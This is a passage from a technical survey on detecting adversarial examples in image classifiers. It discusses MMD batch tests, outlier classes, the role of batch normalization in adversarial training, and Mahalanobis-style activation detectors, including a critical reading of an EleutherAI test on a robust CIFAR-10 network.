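In the Gaussian example, perturbed inputs were four standard deviations from clean ones, so they were easy to find with a clean reference set. Researchers disagree about how far real perturbed inputs are from clean ones. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, concluded early on that the two kinds of input have different distributions. They argue that if perturbed inputs followed the distribution of the training data, the classifier would get them right, which it does not.

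Total variation distance makes this argument exact. Kurakin and colleagues' standard classifier was right on 78.4% of clean photographs and 27.2% of perturbed ones. The set of photographs it classifies correctly therefore differs in probability by 51 percentage points between the two distributions, so their total variation distance is at least 0.51. (This assumes each photograph has one correct label, which the perturbation doesn't change.) But the argument doesn't provide a detector, because checking whether a photograph belongs to that set requires knowing its correct label. For the network trained on half-perturbed batches, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.03. The distributions may still be far apart in that case, but we can't tell from the network's errors.

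### Comparing two batches

Grosse and colleagues tested for a difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from a sample of each:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[f(y)] \Big).$$

In words, it is the largest difference in average value that any function in the family $\mathcal{F}$ shows between $P$ and $Q$. The family depends on a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. Grosse and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The maximum then has a simple formula:

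$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the third is the average similarity between them.

Two finite samples never match exactly, so the test estimates how large the MMD gets by chance. It redraws samples from the available data 10,000 times and records the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of these values are as large as the observed one, the test rejects the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. Grosse and colleagues ran the test on 200 random batches for each batch size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected all 200. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected with a 5% threshold.

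They used three datasets: MNIST digits, Android apps from the DREBIN malware collection, and measurements of blood serum from breast cancer patients and healthy controls (MicroRNA). Their four attacks included the fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack, which changes a few features, choosing at each step the one that does most to cause an error. The other two attacks target simpler models. One shifts inputs across the boundary of a linear classifier, and the other changes the features that send an input down a particular branch of a decision tree. The table gives the smallest batch of perturbed inputs that the test detected with high confidence.

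| Data | Fast gradient sign | Saliency map | Linear classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected at 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

These batches are small, but some of the attacks were easy to detect. The DREBIN features are all 0 or 1, and two of the attacks produce values in between, so checking for such values would detect even a single altered app, without a batch. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign attack used $\varepsilon = 0.275$. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for this dataset, the attack can change each pixel by about 70 brightness steps out of 255, nearly nine times the limit of 8 used in many experiments on photographs.

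The MMD also depends more on how far the inputs moved than on whether the model fails. For samples of 1,000 MNIST digits, it was 0.105 between unaltered training and test data, 0.603 after the fast gradient sign attack and 0.14 after the saliency map attack. The decision tree attack changes about one pixel per digit, and its MMD of 0.1 was no higher than for unaltered data. Blurring the digits without any attack raised the MMD to 1.021. An operator who used this test as an alarm would therefore learn that the data had changed, but not whether the cause was an attacker or something like a dirty lens.

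### Why a batch test can't judge a single input

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot identify individual perturbed inputs, because one input gives too little information about the distribution it came from. Suppose a perturbation shifts some feature from $N(0,1)$ to $N(0.3,1)$. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a threshold on that feature catches 9% of perturbed inputs. If we average the feature over 100 inputs, random variation shrinks by a factor of ten while the shift stays at 0.3, and the same false-positive rate gives a detection rate of 91%.

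An attacker can also hide a few perturbed inputs among many clean ones. Grosse and colleagues found that the test became less reliable as the clean share of a batch rose. This follows from the definition of the MMD, because a batch with a perturbed share of $\lambda$ has $\lambda$ times the MMD from clean data of a fully perturbed batch. Chance variation in the MMD falls roughly as the inverse square root of the batch size, so detection requires about $1/\lambda^2$ times as many inputs. If the test can detect an attack in a batch of 50 when every input is perturbed, it would need a batch of about 5,000 when only a tenth of the inputs are perturbed.

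The same arithmetic applies when the reference is the training distribution of an adversarially trained network. If a share $\lambda$ of that reference is perturbed, the MMD from the reference is $(1-\lambda)$ times the original distance for a fully perturbed batch and $\lambda$ times the original distance for a clean batch. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the two are equal, so a clean batch is just as unusual under the test as a perturbed one. In classical adversarial training, where $\lambda = 1$, only the clean batch differs from the reference. Grosse and colleagues compared perturbed inputs with clean training data, so their description of perturbed inputs as lying outside the training distribution fits their experiments.

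### An additional class for perturbed inputs

To detect individual perturbed inputs, Grosse and colleagues added an outlier class to the classifier. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it, and used the resulting inputs to train a second network. A third of each training batch was perturbed inputs, all labeled "outlier". They then attacked the second network with new inputs.

On MNIST, the second network assigned 83.8% of saliency map inputs to the outlier class, and at least 99.7% of fast gradient sign inputs when $\varepsilon$ was 0.2 or higher. It wrongly assigned about 0.5% of clean digits to that class, and its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On DREBIN, the network seldom detected the attack, although the attacker had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

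The name "outlier class" is misleading if we define OOD relative to the training data. A third of this network's training inputs were perturbed, so perturbed inputs of the same kind are in-distribution for it. The network flags them because it learned a label for them during training, much as it learned one for the digit 7.

The outlier class generalized from one attack to another in one direction only. A network trained on saliency map inputs detected 96.6% of fast gradient sign inputs at $\varepsilon = 0.275$ and 77.2% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A network trained on fast gradient sign inputs detected 9.6% of saliency map inputs and misclassified the other 90.4%. Grosse and colleagues suspect that saliency map inputs lie between the clean classes, while fast gradient sign inputs lie off to one side. They infer this indirectly, because training on saliency map inputs made the network mistake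 more clean digits for outliers. If they are right, perturbed inputs form several distributions rather than one, and some are much closer to clean data than others. They add in a footnote that later researchers defeated their approach with optimization-based attacks, which take more computation.

### Batch normalization and the two-domain claim

Other researchers looked for a difference in the features that networks compute. Their evidence comes from batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a layer (roughly, each learned feature) in two steps:

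$$x \mapsto \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

The layer subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. It then multiplies by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$, both of which the network learns like its other weights. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch. The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, and it uses these after training so that the output for one photograph doesn't depend on which others are processed with it.

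Suppose half of a batch has values from $N(0,1)$ in some channel and the other half from $N(4,1)$. The batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.24. Normalizing with these statistics gives the two groups means of −0.89 and 0.89, each with a standard deviation of 0.45. Normalizing each group separately would give both a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Xie and colleagues kept separate statistics to avoid this distortion.

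Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille applied the idea to robustness in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They proposed that clean and perturbed images come from two different domains, partly because other researchers had trained classifiers to tell them apart. They gave the network a separate set of batch normalization layers for each kind of image and shared all the other layers. With the layers for perturbed images, this change raised the accuracy of mixed training under the 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 38.3%, nearly as high as training on perturbed images alone. With the layers for clean images, accuracy on clean photographs was 79.3%, slightly better than the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images.

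They also tried group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image and so never mixes clean and adversarial images. It gave 39.0% under the same attack without separate layers. Both results seemed to confirm that mixed statistics were the problem. However, mixed training held up with ordinary batch normalization when the perturbation limit was 8 instead of 16, and other researchers had found the same on small datasets. Xie and Yuille suggested that the gap between the domains is smaller in those cases.

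Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, accepted the two-domain claim and removed the normalization layers, using a network designed to train without them. With mixed training on ImageNet, accuracy on clean photographs rose from 59.3% with batch normalization to 74.1% without it, and accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 13.6% to 23.6%. The result is compatible with the claim, but it doesn't show that the normalization statistics caused the lower accuracy, because removing the layers also removes their scale and shift.

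Wang and colleagues also point out that nothing indicates which set of layers a new photograph should go through, and that each set does badly on the other kind of image. A reliable detector for single inputs would solve this by choosing the right set. Separate layers improve training because the training images are already labeled as clean or perturbed, so their success is not evidence that the two kinds can be distinguished from the image alone.

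### Statistics, or scale and shift?

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, noticed that a second batch normalization layer gives clean and adversarial images both separate statistics and a separate scale and shift. To find out which mattered, they trained networks on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 4/255. When the two kinds of image shared the statistics, scale and shift, accuracy under attack fell to almost zero by the end of training. It was above 34% with fully separate layers, and just as high with shared statistics and a separate scale and shift.

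Their results with other kinds of normalization are even harder to reconcile with the two-domain explanation. Group normalization and layer normalization both work on one image at a time, so their statistics never mix clean and adversarial images. Yet networks using either method also failed to match the robustness of separate layers until Rebuffi and colleagues gave clean and adversarial images their own scale and shift. This contradicts Xie and Yuille's result for group normalization. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which succeeds if it produces any wrong label, whereas the earlier attack had to produce one wrong label chosen at random.

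A short calculation shows why the scale and shift can do the job of the statistics. Suppose we want clean inputs to have their own statistics $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$, but the layer has to use shared ones. We can choose a new scale and shift for clean inputs,

$$\gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

and the output is exactly what separate statistics would have given. The reverse doesn't work. With separate statistics and a shared scale and shift, both groups leave the layer with mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $|\gamma|$ in every channel, so the layer can't treat them differently in those respects. This argument holds for a finished network with fixed statistics. It doesn't settle what happens during training, when the statistics change with every batch.

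Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, with equal weight on clean and perturbed images. They made the perturbations with 10 steps of PGD and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. For networks with two branches, the table gives accuracy for the perturbed branch.

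| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | 88.1% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 0.5% |
| separate | separate | 82.8% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 23.1% |
| shared | separate | 81.9% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| separate | shared | 85.5% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 10.6% |

At 16/255, a separate scale and shift gives all the robustness of fully separate layers, while separate statistics give less than half of it. At 8/255, either change alone gives nearly as much robustness as fully separate layers. (The paper elsewhere reports 22.5% instead of 23.1% for fully separate layers at 16/255, so differences of about a point mean little.) Zhang and colleagues present their findings as refuting the earlier emphasis on statistics. That is fair for the larger perturbations, but less so at 8/255, where separate statistics alone raised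 accuracy from 7.0% to 43.0%.

Even there, the benefit probably comes from normalizing the two groups separately during training, not from clean and perturbed images needing different statistics. With a shared scale and shift at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly the same whether the trained network used the clean statistics or the perturbed ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with the statistics deliberately swapped, normalizing perturbed images by clean statistics and clean images by perturbed ones. If each kind of image needed its own statistics, the swap should have greatly reduced accuracy, but at 16/255 the network reached 22.4% under AutoAttack, against 22.5% for the usual arrangement.

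The table also casts doubt on the exception for small datasets and small perturbations. Under 10 steps of PGD at 8/255, the fully shared network scored 49.8%, almost as much as the 51.3% with separate layers. Under AutoAttack, the fully shared network's score fell to 7.0%, a failure that the PGD test alone would have missed.

### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose a two-task hypothesis in place of the two-domain one. In mixed training, the same weights must both classify clean images accurately and resist attacks, and these goals conflict. Separate parameters help because they let the network handle each task differently, even if the inputs look much alike.

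If this is right, the separate parameters needn't be in the normalization layers. Zhang and colleagues kept one set of normalization layers but gave the network two final layers, one for each task. At 16/255, the robust branch reached 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the 22.5% with separate normalization but far above the 0.5% with everything shared. Rebuffi and colleagues separated even fewer parameters. They used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches together with one additional learned vector, and gave clean and perturbed images their own versions of that vector, adding 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 0% to 49.9%, compared with 56.2% for training on perturbed images alone.

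Zhang and colleagues also made a network robust without separate parameters, by penalizing it for giving different outputs on a clean image and its perturbed copy. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 from 0.5% to 23.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.7% to 68.9%. One set of statistics can therefore serve a mixture of both kinds of image, though the large drop in clean accuracy is what one would expect if the tasks conflict.

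Standard remedies for a change of domain don't help against adversarial examples, although the domain view predicts that they should. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, note that some researchers treat adversarial examples as covariate shift, a change in the inputs that shouldn't affect the correct output, such as brighter lighting. But the usual remedies for covariate shift don't work on them. In Xie and Yuille's own experiments, a network trained on clean images still had 0% accuracy under attack after only its batch normalization layers were retrained on perturbed images. Retraining those layers on clean images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 62.3% to 73%. Resistance to attacks evidently depends on the features that the rest of the network learns.

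The normalization statistics may still play some role under the two-task hypothesis. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at 16/255, networks that shared all parameters kept 11.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with layer normalization and 14.5% with group normalization, compared with 0.5% with batch normalization. Mixing statistics across a batch may well make the conflict between the tasks worse. A network's need for separate parameters reflects what it has to do with its inputs, so it doesn't show that a detector could easily tell clean and perturbed inputs apart.

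### Measuring the gap inside a network

Xie and Yuille also gave more direct evidence by plotting the running means and variances of 20 randomly chosen channels. The clean and perturbed layers differed clearly, with larger values for perturbed images. But Zhang and colleagues found that the clean and perturbed images had passed through layers with different scale and shift parameters, so the plot reflected differences in the parameters as well as the inputs.

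To separate the two, they sent both kinds of image through the same branch and recomputed the statistics. The means and variances then nearly coincided in every layer. When they sent the same images through different branches, the large gap returned. Wang and colleagues' version of the plot has the same problem more severely, because it compares two networks trained separately, one on clean images and one on perturbed images, so all the weights differ.

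Zhang and colleagues then compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, in a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images. At a size of 16/255, noise reduced the model's accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while perturbations reduced it to zero. They measured how far each kind of image shifted the batch normalization statistics using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one group must move to match the other. The shift was about the same for perturbed and noisy images.

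Perturbed images are still distributed very differently from clean ones. The network's accuracy is 94% on clean images and zero on perturbed ones, so by the total variation argument the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.94. The means and variances of channels capture little of that difference. A detector that relied on them would have trouble separating perturbed photographs from merely noisy ones, most of which this network still classifies correctly.

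The measured gap also varies between networks. Xie and colleagues estimated it by running clean ImageNet photographs through each network twice, once with the clean normalization layers and once with the perturbed ones, and comparing the accuracies. The difference was 3.4 percentage points in the smallest of eight networks and 1.9 in the largest. They conclude that larger networks represent clean and perturbed images more similarly. All the networks were tested on the same clean photographs, so the variation comes from the networks, including their learned scales and shifts.

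A detector that reads internal features therefore needs reference features from the same network, computed with the same parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' network, a mismatch greatly reduced accuracy. The robust branch was 51.3% accurate under 10 steps of PGD at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 17.1% when they replaced the branch's running statistics with those from the clean branch, but was 51.8% when they recomputed the statistics from clean images sent through the robust branch. A developer who retrains a network but keeps the old reference features could create a similar mismatch, and the detector might then flag both clean and perturbed inputs because the network had changed.

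## Detectors that read activations, before and after adversarial training

A network's activations are the numbers that its layers compute for an input. Many detectors compare an input's activations with those of a reference set, because activations reflect what a photograph shows better than individual pixels do. But adversarial training changes the network, and therefore the activations of every input, clean or perturbed. A detector that works on a standard network may therefore fail on an adversarially trained one, even with the same reference images.

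### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector of this kind that researchers were still testing in 2026. It works with a finished classifier and doesn't require retraining. Write $f(x)$ for the activations in one layer. The designer runs the labelled training images through the network and computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes:

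$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top .$$

$N_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. Since the second formula subtracts each image's own class mean, $\hat\Sigma$ measures the spread within classes and ignores the distances between them. The anomaly score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean:

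$$s(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by looking at how classifiers compute their answers. Suppose the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class, and all classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(c \mid f) \propto \exp\!\Big(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1} f - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c\Big).$$

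This has the same form as a softmax layer, the last step of most classifiers, which turns weighted sums of activations into class probabilities. Other distributions can lead to the same formula, so the match doesn't prove that activations are normally distributed, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they might be. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's output.

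The formula also shows why a classifier can be confident about an input that resembles none of its classes. The Mahalanobis distance includes the term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$, which grows as the activations move away from the origin. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the classifier's probabilities.

The full method combines several layers and changes the input slightly before scoring it. For each layer $\ell$, the detector

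1. finds the class mean nearest to the input's activations;
2. moves every pixel by a small step in the direction that brings the activations closer to that mean, and runs the changed image through the network;
3. computes the distance $s_\ell$ between the new activations and the nearest class mean.

It then takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell$. To keep the covariance matrices small, Lee and colleagues average each channel over the whole image, so each layer contributes one number per channel.

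With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as abnormal data, the basic score from the last layer detected 54.5% of house numbers at a false-positive rate of 5%, the result Dietterich cites. Changing the input raised this to 92.3%, using several layers raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. The basic score needed no abnormal examples, but for the other versions Lee and colleagues used 1,000 normal images and 1,000 house numbers to choose the step size and the layer weights. The detection rate can depend heavily on which abnormal examples are used for tuning. For a CIFAR-100 network with photographs of scenes as the abnormal data, it was 90.9% after tuning on such scenes but 56.6% after tuning on adversarial examples.

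All the results for perturbed images depend on this kind of tuning. Lee and colleagues set aside a tenth of the test images and fitted the layer weights to separate clean images from perturbed ones. They did this once with the attack they later tested on, and once with only the fast gradient sign method. The table gives both AUROCs for a 34-layer network and three other attacks. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign step several times, DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for a small change that causes misclassification.

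| Images | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.996 → 0.989 | 0.916 → 0.781 | 0.958 → 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.969 → 0.964 | 0.853 → 0.820 | 0.918 → 0.910 |
| House numbers | 0.972 → 0.954 | 0.957 → 0.722 | 0.922 → 0.867 |

*Left of each arrow: tuned on the same attack. Right: tuned on the fast gradient sign method only.*

These were strong results in 2018. The best earlier detector in the comparison reached 0.822 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. The paper's introduction gives the 95.8% as a detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, but the results section gives it as an AUROC, which is easier to achieve. The results do not show how well the detector finds perturbed images when its designer has none to tune it on. The method estimates the class means and covariance from clean images but fits the layer weights using attacks, so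 it is partly an anomaly detector and partly a classifier trained to recognise adversarial examples.

An independent comparison by Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, was less favourable. They tested 16 detectors that work on already trained classifiers, using images perturbed by four attacks. They rated the Mahalanobis detector and one later variant as partly robust, and the other 14 as not robust at all. They define "OOD" narrowly, so an image stays in-distribution if a perturbation preserves its meaning.

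### Unusual for the predicted class

Suppose a network distinguishes beagles from teapots, and some feature in a middle layer follows $N(0,1)$ for beagles and $N(6,1)$ for teapots. With equal numbers of each, the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.16 over all images. An attacker alters a photograph of a beagle so that the network calls it a teapot. The feature moves only to 1 in this layer, but later layers amplify the change until the network's answer flips. The feature's value is 0.6 standard deviations from the mean for all images and 1 from the mean for beagles, so the altered photograph looks ordinary by both measures. But the value is 5 standard deviations from the mean for teapots, the class the network assigned to the photograph.

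Lee and colleagues' detector would miss this photograph in this layer, because it measures the distance from the nearest class. Raghuram and colleagues' detector instead measures how unusual an input's activations are among clean reference images that the network assigns to the same class. It also compares the input with the reference images of each true class, since a perturbed photograph must have started out in one of them. For a network with ten classes, this gives eleven scores per layer. An input that is unusual for its predicted class but ordinary for some other class is a good candidate for an adversarial example.

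The paper's own score uses an input's nearest neighbours, the reference images with the most similar activations. The detector counts how many neighbours belong to each class and compares the counts with those typical for the predicted class. If the network classifies a photograph as a teapot and most of its neighbours in a middle layer are beagles, the score is high. Because typical scores differ between layers, the detector converts each layer's score to the share of reference images with a score at least as high, then combines these shares.

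The definition of "anomalous" changes too. A detector that uses all the reference data flags an input if $p(f(x))$ is low, whereas this one flags it if

$$p\big(f(x) \mid \text{predicted class} = \hat c(x)\big)$$

is low. The first density is an average of the second over the predicted classes, weighted by how common they are. An input can therefore be common overall because it resembles beagles, and still be very rare among the images that the network calls teapots.

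A detector that compares an input with its predicted class may miss many attacks on an adversarially trained network, because many of those attacks fail. If the network still classifies an altered photograph of a beagle as a beagle, the predicted class is correct and the photograph may look ordinary in every comparison. This is acceptable if the operator only wants warnings about wrong answers, but it is a serious gap if the operator wants to know when somebody is attacking the system, since failed attempts are also evidence of an attack.

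Perturbed images in the reference set can make a detector miss attacks even when it groups images by predicted class. Suppose half the reference images are perturbed and the network gets 54% of those wrong, as Mądry and colleagues' network did under attack. If the errors are spread evenly over the classes, about 27% of the images assigned to each class are successful attacks. By the limit $\alpha/\lambda$, a threshold that flags 5% of each group would catch at most 18% of such attacks.

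### A test on a robust network

Unlike these experiments, an exploratory test by EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared a standard image classifier with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained classifier was Carmon2019Unlabeled, a CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers.

EleutherAI focused on the Mahalanobis distance because it is simple and had done well in their experiments on language models. The detector distinguished perturbed images from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.8 on the standard network, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on the robust network.

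They also tried a detector based on attribution, which measures how much the activations influence the output. To find out exactly how the output $S$ depends on some activations $a$, one could replace them with other values $a'$ and run the rest of the network again. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient instead, which is much cheaper:

$$\Delta S \approx (a'-a)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

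EleutherAI tested a detector that estimates the effect of replacing the activations with their average along the main directions in which they vary, and looks for inputs where this effect is unusual. On the standard network, the detector's accuracy depended heavily on the layer. On the robust network, its accuracy was marginally better than chance and similar in most layers.

An AUROC of 0.8 sounds better than it is. Suppose the scores of clean and perturbed images follow normal distributions with the same variance, perturbed images score higher on average, and the gap between the means is $d$ standard deviations. Then

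$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to $d \approx 1.2$. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector would catch only 32% of the perturbed images, and at 1% it would catch 13%. "Marginally better than chance" is of no practical use to an operator. An AUROC of 0.55, for example, means a detection rate of 7% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

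EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a short summary of the same project, describes adversarial examples in image classifiers as relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf techniques. That description is generous for an AUROC of 0.8 and wrong for the robust network.

EleutherAI describe the image test in one paragraph, omitting details that affect its interpretation: which images formed the reference, which attack they used, whether they attacked each network separately, and whether an altered image counted as adversarial if the network still classified it correctly. The name Carmon2019Unlabeled suggests that its developers used extra unlabelled images, so the two networks may differ in more than adversarial training.

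How they counted failed attacks could affect the AUROC considerably. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests on a standard CIFAR-10 network, 99.9% of PGD attacks succeeded but only 59% of fast gradient sign attacks did, and attacks on a robust network fail more often. The AUROC for a mix of successful and failed attacks is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.8 on successful attacks and 0.5 on failed ones. If every attack on the standard network succeeds but only 40% of those on the robust network do, the detector's overall AUROC falls from 0.8 to 0.62, even though it detects successful attacks equally well on both. For the AUROC to fall to 0.53, 90% of the attacks would have to fail.

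### Perturbed references and overlapping features

If failed attacks did not cause most of the drop to chance, there are two main explanations. The reference for the robust network may have included perturbed images, as its training data presumably did. The detector would then treat perturbed images as normal, and an AUROC of 0.5 would be unsurprising if half the reference was perturbed. Alternatively, the robust network may give clean and perturbed images nearly the same activations, in which case the detector would fail with any reference.

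The details that EleutherAI report make a clean reference more likely. They say they applied "the same detectors" that they used on language models, where they computed the mean and covariance from a trusted set without anomalies. Their code is a version of cupbearer, a software library for this kind of research. A worked example on PyPI's *cupbearer* page, which documents an early version, fits a Mahalanobis detector to clean images only, although the example involves planted triggers instead of adversarial perturbations. If the image test also used a clean reference, the explanation must lie in the network.

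An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how a network can cause this. Suppose each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the correlation between the two is 0.98. A network could use their difference as a feature, which has a standard deviation of only 0.05 because neighbouring pixels are usually alike, or their sum, which has a standard deviation of 0.50. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 can shift either feature by 0.063, which is 1.25 standard deviations for the difference but only 0.13 for the sum.

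A detector fitted only to clean images can flag high values of whichever feature the network uses. If the attacker always pushes that feature up by the full amount, the AUROC is 0.81 for the network that uses the difference and 0.54 for the one that uses the sum, even though the reference data are clean in both cases. If both features help to identify the label, adversarial training favours the sum, because the attacker can do less damage to it. Adversarial training therefore makes the network more robust but also makes attacks harder for this detector to find.

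The direction of the attack also matters. To change the difference, the attacker brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. If an experimenter perturbed images against the first network and then showed them to the second, the second network's feature would not change, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

A general limit applies to all detectors that read the same activations. Let $T$ be the total variation distance between the activations of clean inputs and those of perturbed inputs. At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most $T$. Adding this up over all thresholds gives

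$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \tfrac12(1-T)^2 .$$

If $T$ is 0.05, no detector can score above 0.55, and if $T$ is 0, no detector can beat chance. This limit does not depend on the reference set, so choosing a cleaner reference set cannot raise it.

However, adversarial training doesn't force $T$ to be small. It trains the network to give the right answer on perturbed images, and a middle layer can still carry clear traces of a perturbation as long as they don't affect later layers much. The nearly identical means and variances that Zhang and colleagues measured within one branch suggest overlap, but two distributions can have the same mean and variance in every channel and still differ in how the channels vary together.

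### Overlap with the wrong class

The activations of clean and adversarial inputs can overlap in standard networks too. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, trained a network to map each handwritten digit to a point near the centre for its class. They then altered digits to bring their points as close as possible to the centre for a chosen wrong class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The altered digits formed tight clusters near the wrong centres, even though they came from many different classes and didn't look alike. In a plot of the last layer, these clusters overlapped with those of the clean digits. The researchers conclude that a detector based on distance can hardly tell altered digits from clean ones.

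The attack in this experiment was designed to reduce the distance that such a detector measures, so some overlap is expected. Joe and colleagues found similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in networks protected by three earlier detection methods. Some of their evidence is two-dimensional plots of higher-dimensional activations, and points that overlap in such a plot may be separate in the full space. The experiment didn't use adversarial training, so it doesn't show that adversarial training causes overlap.

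When an altered image's activations overlap with those of clean images, the consequence depends on the class of the clean images. In Joe and colleagues' network, an altered 3 has activations like those of a clean 7, and the network wrongly classifies it as a 7. In a robust network that resists the attack, an altered 3 has activations like those of a clean 3, and the network classifies it correctly. Both overlaps would give an AUROC near 0.5, but the detector misses an error only in the first case.

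Joe and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to put adversarial examples in their own cluster. They report that this reduced the attacker's worst-case success rate by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, compared with existing detectors. This method resembles Grosse and colleagues' outlier class, whereas adversarial training with correct labels teaches a network to treat an altered 3 like any other 3. The goals of robust answers and easy detection therefore conflict when both rely on the same layer.

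### When the Mahalanobis distance misses a real difference

An AUROC near chance is weaker evidence of overlap than it seems, because the Mahalanobis distance becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows. If a layer has $n$ features and its activations are normally distributed, the squared distance of clean inputs from the mean has an average of $n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$. A perturbation that shifts the activations by $\Delta$ standard deviations in total raises that average by $\Delta^2$. With 512 features, as in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 32.

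A shift of one standard deviation then raises the Mahalanobis detector's average score by only 1, which is small compared with the random variation in scores, so the AUROC is 0.51. If every perturbed input has a shift of this size in the same direction, a detector that measures only that direction has an AUROC of 0.76. The Mahalanobis detector needs a shift of about 6.3 standard deviations to reach 0.8. The drop that EleutherAI found could therefore mean that perturbed images still move the robust network's activations, but less than before. EleutherAI's attribution detector measures only the changes that affect the output, which may be why it did slightly better, though a difference that small could also be due to chance.

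Large shifts have the opposite effect, because the score grows with the square of the shift. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested the detector on images with very large changes designed to leave the network's answer unchanged. The attack lowers the loss for the correct label while keeping the image at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10 it turned recognisable objects into coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence. A second, independently trained network recognised only 48.5% of the images at the largest setting.

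Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean images that had not been used to fit that detector. The detectors based on the network's confidence and on the energy score, another function of the network's outputs, caught none of the altered images. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of them, but the alterations were very large. Borji's images were a Euclidean distance of about 16 from the originals, whereas changing each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by no more than 8/255 gives a distance of at most 1.7. The result shows that the detector finds large changes, but gives little reason to expect it to find the small perturbations used in adversarial training.

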